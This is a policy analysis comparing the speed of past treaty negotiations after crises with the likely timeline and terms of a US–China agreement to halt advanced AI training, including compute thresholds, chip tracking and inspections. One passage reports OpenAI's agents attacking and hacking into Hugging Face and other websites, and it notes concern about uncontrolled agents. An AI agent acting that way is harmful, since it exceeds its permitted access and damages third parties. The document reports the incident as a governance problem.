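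The work had started two years earlier, in September 1968, when the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, asked for a study of measures against hijacking. The Commonwealth's *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft* counts 67 hijackings from 1930 to 1967, then 35 in 1968 and 87 in 1969. A group of thirteen states wrote a first draft in 1969. ICAO's Legal Committee revised it and in March 1970 voted 17 to none to present it to governments as a final draft, according to ICAO (1970).

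By July 1970 the conference was set for December. When a British MP asked for more speed, a minister replied that ICAO's rules gave governments at least six months to study a draft (Hansard, 1970). The MP asked again after Dawson's Field, and in October the minister answered that it would not be possible to change the arrangements (Hansard, 1970). The conference opened on 1 December with 77 states taking part. It adopted the convention on 15 December by 73 votes to none, with Algeria and Chile abstaining (Hansard, 1970). The adoption came 27 months after ICAO's request, and the convention entered into force ten months later, on 14 October 1971.

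The hijackings may have made the text stronger. Volpe and Stewart (1970), in *Aircraft Hijacking*, report that the American government thought the final convention tougher than the draft. Volpe was the US Secretary of Transportation and Stewart a member of the delegation, so they had reason to think well of the result, but they can point to a rule that delegates added at The Hague. It requires every party to be able to try any hijacker found on its territory whom it does not extradite, wherever the hijacking took place. The ozone hole probably also strengthened the Montreal Protocol.

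The United States also wanted a new measure against hijacking. On 11 September President Nixon called on other countries to suspend air services to any state that refused to punish or extradite hijackers who took hostages for "international blackmail". ICAO's Council met a week later at American request. It declined to adopt the American resolution but asked states to consult one another about joint action, which might include suspending flights. By late October, within seven weeks of the hijackings, American officials had presented a full draft convention on sanctions.

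Governments never adopted the sanctions proposal. *Concerted Action Against States Found in Default of their International Obligations* (1973) reports that ICAO's members met in Vienna in mid-1971 and voted 28 to 24 in committee to move the subject to another part of the legal work programme, which in effect shelved it. The Soviet Union, France and ten Arab states voted with the majority. Some governments held that only the UN Security Council could impose such sanctions. ICAO revived the idea after gunmen killed 26 people at Lod Airport in Israel in May 1972, but ICAO's *Resolution Concerning Unlawful Interference With Civil Aviation* (1973) notes that meetings in Rome in 1973 again failed to agree on any new convention.

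### Nuclear safety after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, and more than 160,000 people had to leave their homes. Governments already had a treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, with regular meetings and support from the IAEA. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment to it. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), the amendment would have added one paragraph to the article on the design and construction of nuclear plants.

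The parties decided in April 2014 to hold a conference on the proposal, according to *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* on Germany's official nuclear safety portal. They met in Vienna on 9 February 2015, almost four years after the accident, and approved a non-binding declaration instead of the proposal. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reports that 77 countries adopted the declaration, while World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change* reports that about 72 attended the meeting. The higher figure is probably the convention's whole membership.

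The main obstacle was the cost of improving old reactors. According to an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2015), a Washington research institute, countries with older plants, above all the United States, worried that the amendment would force them to close some. Russia, the largest exporter of reactors, also opposed it. Swissinfo reported, citing eight European and American diplomats, that envoys of the two countries were working together against the proposal even though the crisis in Ukraine had brought their relations to a post-Cold War low. Hostility between the great powers therefore does not explain why the proposal met resistance.

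Opponents gave other reasons in public. One diplomat quoted in elEconomista's *US Europeans row over postFukushima nuclear safety step* called the issue "a matter of national sovereignty". Others argued that national parliaments would take years to ratify an amendment, according to The Japan Times (2015). This was plausible, since ratification is often slow, but it also suited governments that did not want the amendment anyway.

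According to the IAEA, the conference's president, Rafael Grossi of Argentina, offered the declaration once it was clear that the Swiss text could not win consensus. The declaration contains safety objectives for new plants, which the parties agreed to take up in their regular reviews. Switzerland could have asked for a vote on its own text, which would have needed a two-thirds majority. But its nuclear regulator, ENSI, pointed out that the opponents could then have refused to ratify, whereas countries could apply the declaration's principles without delay.

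The timing may also have hurt the proposal. Switzerland made it 33 months after the accident, far later than governments had acted after Chernobyl. An earlier proposal would have met less complacency, but the United States would still have had its old reactors.

### Prior text, and agreements without it

The best explanation for the speed of the experts who negotiated after Chernobyl is that they started from drafts written by IAEA staff. But having a draft doesn't explain speed in general. It didn't bring quick agreement after Fukushima, even though the proposed amendment was one paragraph long and governments had more than a year to read it. States adopted the Kigali Amendment seven years after they first saw a draft, while delegates in London in 1913 had little to work from and still finished in ten weeks.

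The broadest evidence on preparation is Bennett's study for the Secure World Foundation, which traced most arms control texts back years or decades. Scientists in some governments worked for about thirty years on ways to verify a chemical weapons ban, and the end of the Cold War gave diplomats the chance to use the results in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Bennett accepts that states sometimes produce a new treaty without such groundwork, but says this is far from usual, especially for successful treaties.

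Preparation doesn't guarantee a treaty. Governments have talked for decades about a Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty, which would ban producing fissile material for nuclear weapons, but according to Bennett they have not begun formal negotiations. He notes that his interviewees were more Western than diplomats worldwide, so many of them probably remember preparation that only rich countries with their own laboratories can afford.

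Where a draft already existed, some of the speed may have come from the bargaining that produced it. Thirteen governments wrote the hijacking draft together and a larger committee approved it without a dissenting vote, so governments had already settled many of their differences. The American draft on sanctions was equally complete as a legal text, but only one government had written it, and it was not adopted. A research institute could save lawyers some time by writing an AI treaty in advance, but its draft would not contain any concessions that the United States and China had made to each other.

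It is hard to find a clear case in which states reached a binding agreement within a year of a shock, without prior text, and gave up something they valued. The nearest candidates each fail on at least one count:

| Agreement | Time from shock to text | Why it does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at sea, 1914 | 21 months | Took too long, though many of the rules were new |
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | 235 days | Only set up a communications link |
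| Convention on sabotage of aircraft, 1971 | 19 months | Took too long and borrowed articles from the hijacking draft |
| Syria, 2013 | 37 days | Relied on an existing treaty |

On 21 February 1970, explosions damaged two European airliners in flight, and one of them, a Swissair plane, crashed, killing 47 people. Eleven European governments called for an emergency ICAO assembly, which met in June and ordered a draft convention on sabotage. The Legal Committee wrote the draft in London that autumn, and states adopted the convention in Montreal on 23 September 1971, as The Commonwealth recounts. The convention's list of offences was new and included placing a bomb on an aircraft and damaging air navigation equipment. But Volpe and Stewart say the committee took many of the other articles from the hijacking draft, including the duty to extradite suspects or refer them for prosecution.

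A qualifying agreement may well exist. Lists of treaties don't record how much text the negotiators started with, so a short agreement between two countries after a minor crisis would be easy to miss. The lack of a prominent example is still informative, because a treaty that governments wrote from scratch in a few months, and that required real sacrifices from them, would probably be famous.

### Four other explanations

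In these cases, the number of parties mattered less to the speed of a negotiation than whether any government with the power to ruin the agreement wanted to. After Fukushima, two such governments were enough to stop an amendment that many others supported. Three governments settled the 1963 test ban in ten days, but the same three had been negotiating since 1958, so their small number cannot explain why they succeeded when they did. Large groups have also been quick. The Hague conference had 77 delegations and adopted its text in two weeks, and 62 states took part in the Chernobyl talks. Trade negotiations tend to last longer with more parties, however, so the number of parties probably matters on average.

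Dropping the hardest issue seems to have helped in every fast case. Kennedy and Khrushchev gave up on a ban that covered underground tests, and at Vienna in 2015 the parties agreed unanimously once they had dropped the binding amendment. The best counterexample is the Pandemic Agreement, where negotiators gained very little time by moving the dispute over pathogens into an annex, because nobody can sign the agreement without the annex. Leaving an issue out saves time only if the rest of the agreement can take effect without it.

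This explanation is more prone to hindsight than the others. Nearly every treaty, fast or slow, leaves something out, and observers identify the "hardest" issue afterwards by looking at what is missing. Wan and colleagues found that almost 40 per cent of 128 arms control agreements have no oversight arrangements, not even a procedure for consultation. If states so often omit verification from agreements made at every speed, its absence from a fast agreement tells us little about why that agreement was fast.

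Existing institutions gave governments a place to meet and staff to write drafts after Chernobyl, and provided inspectors for Syria. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from their cases that governance after a crisis works best when it builds on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring systems. WHO had all of these in 2020, but its members still took more than five years to adopt an agreement, which fits the conclusion poorly. The test ban is more direct evidence against the conclusion, because the standing disarmament committee in Geneva made no progress in the winter after the Cuban crisis, and the three powers succeeded only after they left it. Institutions can also slow governments down, as ICAO's six-month rule did in 1970.

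Agreement on the cause of the harm is the weakest of the five explanations. It fits the *Titanic*, because two official inquiries had reported before the conference met, and Dawson's Field, where nobody doubted what had happened. But states adopted the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing over what had caused the ozone hole. In 2013 the United States and Russia disagreed about who had fired the rockets but still agreed on what to do with Syria's chemical weapons. After Fukushima, governments accepted that nuclear safety had to improve but not that a treaty should require it. Negotiators appear to need agreement on a remedy, and they can sometimes reach it for different reasons. Evidence about causes probably affects how strict a treaty is more than how quickly states agree to it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out CFCs completely only after scientists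 had firmly blamed them for the damage.

### Why the explanations cannot be separated

The five factors, each either present or absent, could combine in 32 ways, but the nine cases in the table cover only a few of these combinations because the factors tend to occur together. The IAEA, for example, had written guidelines before the Chernobyl accident, and such guidelines usually leave out whatever an organisation's members could not agree on. It is therefore hard to separate the institution's effect on the speed of the Chernobyl conventions from the effects of having a text ready and leaving out disputed issues.

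Two pairs of negotiations come closest to a fair comparison. After the hijackings of 1970, the members of ICAO completed one convention, on punishing hijackers, and abandoned another, which would have imposed sanctions on governments. After COVID-19, the members of WHO amended the International Health Regulations in two years but took much longer over the Pandemic Agreement. Within each pair the crisis, the institution and the membership were the same, so none of these can explain the difference. But in both pairs the more successful negotiation had both an older shared text and an easier subject, so the comparison can't show which of the two mattered more. Punishing individuals was easier to agree on than punishing governments, and the negotiators of the health regulations could leave the argument over vaccines to the Pandemic Agreement negotiations.

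The remaining two cases roughly separate the effect of having a prior text from the effect of the subject's difficulty. After Fukushima, states already had a text, but the subject was hard and they refused to be bound. After the airliner bombings of 1970, they reached a binding agreement in 19 months with only part of a text, on an easier subject. This suggests that the difficulty of the subject largely determines whether states agree at all, while prior text affects how soon they finish. That is a reasonable guess, but it depends on two cases, both in industries where most governments wanted to keep the public's confidence.

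None of the five factors measures how much the governments wanted an agreement, which may matter most. The Soviet Union rejected the limited test ban in August 1962 and accepted it the next summer, although the draft had hardly changed. Historians can list reasons for the change, but they mostly infer that a government was willing because it later signed. A larger sample would not solve this problem unless researchers also had evidence from before the outcome of what each government wanted, such as its instructions to negotiators.

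### How a crisis opens and closes an opportunity

Political scientists call a sudden event that draws attention to a problem a "focusing event", and the period in which governments are ready to act on it a "policy window". Wilkinson and colleagues describe how a crisis might open such a window internationally, by shortening the time for decisions, weakening those who would normally veto action, and making coordination look like a solution to a risk that experts have long understood. The Chernobyl conventions fit this account well, but Fukushima does not, because the governments with the most reactors still objected and could still block action.

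Bennett also found that arms control treaties mostly follow a disaster or an imminent threat, but he adds that events can also end an opportunity for a treaty. According to his interviewees, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on anti-satellite weapons when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and the two governments dropped it as a direct result. A crisis over something else might similarly end talks that follow an AI crisis.

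The opportunity can also end once states have a treaty. Of the ten treaties Bennett examined, only the Chemical Weapons Convention gained further protocols, and its negotiators had essentially planned those from the start. He suggests that governments may lose interest after signing an agreement. The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure shows that this is avoidable.

A crisis can also speed up the ratification of a treaty that states have already signed. ICAO began studying crimes on aircraft in 1950, and states signed a convention on them in Tokyo in 1963. A few hijackings of American planes in 1961 led negotiators to add an article on returning seized aircraft and letting passengers continue their journey. For six years, too few states ratified the convention for it to enter into force. Volpe and Stewart say the wave of hijackings in 1968 and 1969 prompted the United States to ratify,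 which brought the convention into force in December 1969. After a crisis, governments may find it quicker to ratify an old treaty than to negotiate a new one.

The contrary view is that a crisis produces hasty rules that fit only the disaster that prompted them. American hijacking law is a fair example. After three hijackings in 1961, Congress made air piracy a federal crime, and President Kennedy signed the law on 5 September, a month after the third. No American airliner was hijacked from 1962 to 1964. But the United States could not enforce the law against hijackers who flew to Cuba and stayed there, because Congress had no power over the country that took them in, and in 1969 there were 33 successful hijackings of American aircraft.

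The Hague convention was also narrow, covering only offenders who are on board, as The Commonwealth explains. Someone who hid explosives on a plane, got off and threatened by radio to set them off would not have committed the offence. Neither would an accomplice who smuggled guns aboard and left before take-off. The thirteen states that wrote the first draft in 1969 had meant to leave out accomplices on the ground, and the conference rejected an attempt to include them, so haste was not the reason for the narrow scope. The 1971 sabotage convention later covered the explosives case.

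Wilkinson and colleagues share some of the critics' concern. They write that crises have often led to governance, but not reliably to good governance, and that rules made without preparation may be badly designed and prone to failure. They propose preparing earlier. This should help prevent drafting errors, such as the inconsistent definitions in the two Chernobyl conventions, but it would help less with issues that governments leave out on purpose, such as compensation after Chernobyl.

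## What an AI halt negotiation would have to settle, and what it could start from

Governments negotiating an AI halt would have to settle at least seven questions: which training to stop, how to measure the limit, which sites to cover, who inspects them, what to exempt, how long the halt lasts, and how a party can leave. As of December 2026, the United States and China have not publicly agreed on wording for any of these. Researchers have published proposals for most of them, and a few older treaties contain clauses that negotiators could adapt.

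Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a complete example treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose technical governance team wants governments to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until developers can build it safely. The proposals in the table are theirs.

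| Question | What exists | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Which training to stop | Published proposal | New training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations |
| How to measure the limit | Published proposal | Total number of operations in a training run |
| Which sites to cover | Published proposal | Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s |
| Who inspects | Published proposal, and the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention | A technical body, alongside separate American and Chinese checks |
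| What to exempt | Published proposal | Use of existing systems, and training runs below 10²² operations |
| How long it lasts | Published proposal | Until developers can build superintelligence safely, potentially decades |
| How a party leaves | Wording in arms control treaties | Three months' notice, as in the Limited Test Ban Treaty |

### Where to set the limit

The operations in the table are floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. The MIRI proposal would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require neither for smaller runs.

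The upper limit is below the amount of computation used to train some existing models. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Companies could keep using such models, but nobody could train a new one on the same scale, so the proposal is much stricter than a freeze at the current frontier. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities. Governments that only wanted to stop the next generation of systems would need a much higher limit, and would struggle to agree on one for the same reason.

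The limit chosen would also affect who stays ahead. Because existing systems would remain in use, a low limit could preserve any lead American companies had when the halt began, while a higher one would leave Chinese developers room to catch up. Yet Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, so each government might believe that the same clause favoured the other.

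Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. Developers keep improving their algorithms and data, so in a few years a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could be far more capable than one trained with the same number today. A limit on capability would address what governments fear more directly, but a developer can't be sure what a system can do until after training it. Scher and colleagues would keep the computing limit and let the parties change it later, much as the Montreal Protocol let its parties tighten their cuts.

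Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. This closes a gap, but it may be the hardest part of the proposal to negotiate, because inspectors can count chips, whereas a new training method can begin as a few pages of mathematics. They would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods, to find forbidden research.

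### Which computers to cover, and on what terms

The proposal would prohibit groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would leave most small users alone. A rough calculation shows how it fits with the limits on training. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about half its rated peak at low precision, then 16 of them would reach the upper limit in:

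10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) = 6.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

A small unmonitored cluster would reach the lower limit of 10²² operations in about a week. Its owner could therefore easily carry out a run that needed approval, but a forbidden run would take a long time unless the owner linked many such clusters. A hundred of them, working together without losing any speed, would reach 10²⁴ operations in a week. They would lose some speed in practice, but negotiators would still need a rule for separate sites working on the same training run.

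Governments would also have to decide whether the limits applied to their armed forces and intelligence agencies. An exemption would make the agreement easier to accept but could make it almost useless, because a state could move its most advanced training to a military site. After Chernobyl, negotiators exempted nuclear weapons accidents from the duty to notify and still created a useful warning system, but a halt with the same exemption would stop only civilian training.

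MIRI proposes that the halt continue until developers can build superintelligence safely. This is more demanding than a fixed term because someone would have to decide when that condition was met. A fixed term would postpone that argument until the halt came up for renewal.

The test ban's withdrawal clause would need some changes. Its three months' notice made sense for nuclear tests, which other states could detect, but could be too short for AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A government that gave notice and resumed training three months later could gain a large part of such a lead before its rivals had restarted their programmes. Longer notice would reduce this advantage, but a government that felt threatened might then leave without giving any.

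### Whether anyone could check compliance

Scher and colleagues divide verification into finding the AI chips that already exist, tracking new ones, and checking what the chips are doing. Tracking new chips looks easiest because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and the equipment to produce them. To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, data on electricity use, and short-notice inspections.

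Even with a complete list of chips, inspectors would not know who was using them. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Under a halt, a company could similarly rent computing power in another country to train a system, so the agreement would have to cover customers as well as owners.

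Checking what the chips are doing is the least developed part. Inspectors would have to distinguish training a new system from running an old one. Scher and colleagues propose eventually doing this with tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, but their proposed coalition would still have to develop these. Until then, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. A halt agreed this winter would therefore depend on inspectors inside data centres. No international body employs such inspectors, whereas an experienced inspectorate already existed for Syria.

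Scher and colleagues say the design of their plan would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. They also set out a staged version that builds up to the full agreement. Governments could begin by declaring large data centres and add inspections as they trained staff. During the early stages, each government would have to trust the others a good deal.

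Inspection also meets the strongest political resistance. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) and training processes. They add that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home. A method that showed how much training a chip had done without exposing the weights might meet the Chinese objection, but it would not address the American one.

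### What the published drafts can and cannot supply

Researchers have been drafting treaties of this kind for at least three years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It drew on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation that other researchers proposed the same year. Negotiators starting tomorrow would have several structures to copy and a list of terms to define.

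Under the MIRI proposal, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and each could verify the other's compliance by its own means. The council would be kept small to make the agreement easier to change. Other states would join later, attracted by security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, or under pressure from sanctions. Scher and colleagues think a halt limited to the two leading countries would probably last only a couple of years before another developer caught up.

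The MIRI draft is a guess by American researchers about what Washington and Beijing would accept. When Gromyko went through the Anglo-American draft in Moscow in 1963, each side learned within a day which two clauses were in dispute. Neither government has gone through the MIRI draft in that way, so nobody knows how many clauses China would object to. Officials can begin from a text they did not write. They did so after Chernobyl, but the IAEA staff who wrote those drafts had based them on guidelines that government experts had already worked through.

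Another difficulty is that governments may not share the drafters' aims. Scher and colleagues wrote their text to prevent human extinction, which they consider the likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. They argue that a halt would also reduce other dangers, such as mass unemployment and misuse, and that people who do not share their main fear might still support it. But a government alarmed by one serious cyberattack might find a halt of several decades far out of proportion and want to rewrite the clauses on duration and research.

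### What the United States and China have agreed so far

The two governments at least have a forum. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two sides are discussing the systems MIRI wants to prevent.

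The announcement came 76 days after OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and 71 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. By comparison, the American and Soviet governments took 235 days after the Cuban Missile Crisis to agree on their hotline.

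The attack probably did not start the process, since Beijing had already confirmed in May that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). But the attack may have made the incident channel seem more useful. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP explainer in The Straits Times, says OpenAI's admission that its agents had hacked into websites brought the problem of uncontrolled agents to the forefront. It quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who said it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an attack was not deliberate if such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure.

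The channel was still largely undefined two months later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Chinese and US officials held a first AI dialogue in September during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The next was due by November. The Taiwanese news site UDN (聯合新聞網) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. Three days before that date, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as planned. Whether it took place is unconfirmed.

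The proposed agenda had little to do with stopping training. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, listed a shared classification of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents and wider international participation. It argued that the reporting rules needed deadlines and consequences for governments that ignored them. Such an arrangement would demand more than the one announced in September, but it would still be closer to the Chernobyl notification convention than to a halt.

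Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Negotiators could therefore start from a shared principle, but they would have no agreed wording. The agreement also concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not limit AI training.

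The United States also has a domestic text, a White House accord that Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The outside auditors might later help inspectors because they would know how the companies keep their records. But China is not a party, and agreeing to an audit is much less than a halt would require.

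### Chatham House's three conditions

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" treaties so that decision-makers with little time need not negotiate from scratch. Their proposal covers AI agreements in general and does not call for a halt. They set three conditions for such a treaty to work.

States must first agree on the scope and function of an AI halt treaty. In the earliest draft, they should agree on the main obligations, the language, the means of implementation and, in general terms, how to handle compliance and enforcement. The text must also be adaptable, with separate parts that governments can combine to suit the crisis and a procedure for amending the text. Those who carry out the treaty must be ready to use existing enforcement mechanisms, alone or alongside new ones.

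For a halt, researchers working alone could meet only the condition about adaptability. They could write separate modules on notification, data-centre declarations, inspections and training limits, and leave the numbers blank, as the chairman of the Montreal negotiations did with the size of the first cut. The other two conditions depend on governments. The nearest existing mechanism for controlling AI chips is probably export licensing by the United States, which uses it to hold China back. China opposed November's new restrictions and is unlikely to accept the same system as neutral enforcement of a treaty.

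The proposal by Wilkinson and colleagues also contains some tension. They want states to agree in general terms on enforcement at the start, but they also say that drafting before a crisis is easier because governments can defer complex questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty. Both could be true for many agreements, since an outline may be enough at first. In an AI halt, however, most of the disagreement would be about enforcement. If the parties deferred it, they could have a draft treaty ready on the day of the crisis and still face the hardest part of the negotiation.

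### Objections to drafting in advance

Governments that oppose a halt may refuse to draft one. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reports. Some members of Congress disagree, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. But the President decides what American diplomats negotiate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

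Officials could still prepare a text without endorsing it. In 1962 the Kennedy administration drafted a limited test ban treaty as a fallback while still asking for a comprehensive one. A government that dislikes a halt also has a self-interested reason to work out which terms it could accept, since its rival may propose its own draft after a crisis. This work might well stay secret, in which case neither side would learn much about what the other would accept. Informal meetings between experts could help with that, though experts can't make concessions for their governments.

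A prepared text may also not fit the crisis that comes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already had enough training to do so, and a halt that left existing systems in use would not have taken them out of service. Wilkinson and colleagues mention other possible crises, such as frozen financial markets and autonomous weapons. After either of those, governments might want to restrict how banks or armies use AI but see no reason to limit training. A modular text would let them pick the parts they needed, but some parts depend on others. For example, a limit on training would achieve little without the module on tracking chips.

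Some supporters of an AI treaty doubt that the lack of a treaty text is the main problem. They think governments first need to agree on a goal, and negotiators can then work out the rules. They point to the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union answered with a different plan, and the two never agreed on how control should work. A detailed American plan for AI could meet the same response. But "safe" and "dangerous" are vague enough that two governments could announce a common goal and mean different things by it. If American and Chinese officials can agree on a shared classification of AI risks, it would help them find out whether they mean the same thing.

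## How long an AI halt negotiation would take without a prepared text

Without a prepared text, a few states would probably need one to three years to agree on an AI halt, and longer to get inspectors into data centres. Their leaders could make a joint pledge within months. These ranges come from adding up intervals from the earlier cases and are shorter than the most detailed published forecast. In 2023 Oliver Guest, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimated that the United States and China would take about four years from the moment of alarm to sign an agreement on training runs, with a 90 per cent interval of two to eight years.

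### Guest's four years

Guest had in mind an agreement to ban large training runs that seemed likely to produce powerful but misaligned AI systems, meaning ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Members would check compliance through activity logs on chips and inspections of data centres, and would stop exporting AI chips to non-members. This is close to an AI halt, but it would allow large training runs that members considered safe.

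He counts from a "risk awareness moment", when influential people become so worried about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures are possible, though not inevitable. That moment may come after the shock. If officials spent three months working out what had happened before they became alarmed, that would add three months to the four years.

Guest started from the average negotiating times of five groups of past agreements and gave each group a weight.

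| Reference class | Weight | Mean time | Period measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia | 10% | 3.4 years | Start of formal talks to signature |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years | Start of formal talks to signature |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements of richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force |
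| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years | First written proposal to signature |

The weighted average is:

(0.1 × 3.4) + (0.2 × 3.9) + (0.2 × 9.4) + (0.2 × 2.9) + (0.3 × 3.2) = 4.54 years

The safeguards agreements have a fifth of the weight but contribute about two-fifths of this total. Under them, countries without nuclear weapons let the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. These agreements are a poor match for a halt because each is between one country and an agency, not between rivals. Guest also timed them to entry into force, but timed the others to signature. Without the safeguards agreements, the remaining weights add up to 0.8 and the average falls to 2.66 ÷ 0.8, or about 3.3 years.

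The other classes also have weaknesses. Half the weight is on data that Simonelli collected, and the great-power class is a subset of the multilateral one, so some agreements count twice. Guest acknowledges that such overlap makes the spread of times look narrower than it is. Some of the arms control talks also started from an older treaty. New START, one of his examples, replaced an earlier agreement on the same weapons.

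Guest moved down from 4.5 years to four, mainly because he expected frightened governments to hurry. Subtracting the same half-year from 3.3 years gives a little under three. His forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the safeguards agreements belong in the comparison.

The four-year estimate also applies only if governments negotiate seriously and eventually succeed. Guest gave this about a 40 per cent chance, assuming that officials and the public in both countries were alarmed and that campaigners pushed hard for an agreement. He multiplied two guesses: a 60 per cent chance that the United States and its allies would first agree on their aims, and a 70 per cent chance that serious talks with China would follow. If four years is the median, the chance of a signed agreement is about 20 per cent within four years of the alarm and only about 2 per cent within two.

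Guest thought it about 70 per cent likely that within six months of signature the agreement would be fully in force, or that states would be mostly following it informally. If it took longer, he expected the cause to be verification, because distrustful governments would insist on thorough checks that would take time to set up. Another researcher who built on his forecast guessed that a new inspectorate would need about six months to carry out its first inspection, and six to twelve months to put oversight fully into practice. Help from chip companies might cut this to between one and three months. Neither researcher based these guesses on a systematic study of how long past inspectorates took to start work.

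The same researcher would have expected the negotiations themselves to last one to two years, but deferred to Guest's estimate of four years because Guest had studied the question in more depth. Their agreement is therefore not independent support for the four-year estimate.

More recent forecasts mostly give the odds of a treaty, not the time it would take to negotiate one. In July 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus (2024) gave a 19 per cent chance of an AI treaty between the United States and China by 2030, 30 per cent by 2035 and 40 per cent by 2040. An earlier version of the question, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, had almost the same odds in October 2024. Both questions cover any treaty that controls or monitors AI development, so a modest agreement on monitoring would count. Neither is conditional on a crisis, and both sets of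 odds predate the two governments' current dialogue on AI.

### Estimates for three kinds of agreement

The estimates in the next table come from simple arithmetic on the historical intervals and are given in rounded months. No researcher has published them as a forecast, and they assume that governments eventually agree. The first column covers a joint pledge without verification. The second covers a treaty among a few states, with limited verification such as declarations of large data centres and inspections of the biggest ones. The third covers a treaty open to every state, with full inspections.

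| Stage | Joint pledge | Treaty among a few states | Wide treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock to mandate | No separate mandate | 1–7 months | 1–22 months |
| Mandate to agreed text | 2–8 months, from the shock | 10–30 months | 31–40 months |
| Agreed text to entry into force | None needed | 3–16 months | 21–51 months |
| Entry into force to first inspections | No inspections | 6–12 months | 0–12 months |
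| **Shock to agreed text** | **2–8 months** | **11–37 months** | **32–62 months** |
| **Shock to first inspections** | **No inspections** | **20–65 months** | **53–125 months** |

The shortest and longest totals are less likely than those in between, because they would occur only if every stage went quickly or every stage went slowly.

The estimate for the joint pledge is 71 to 235 days. The lower figure is the time between Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack on it and the announcement of the US–China incident channel. The higher figure is how long the hotline agreement took after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Neither agreement required a government to give up anything important, so a pledge to stop training may take longer than both.

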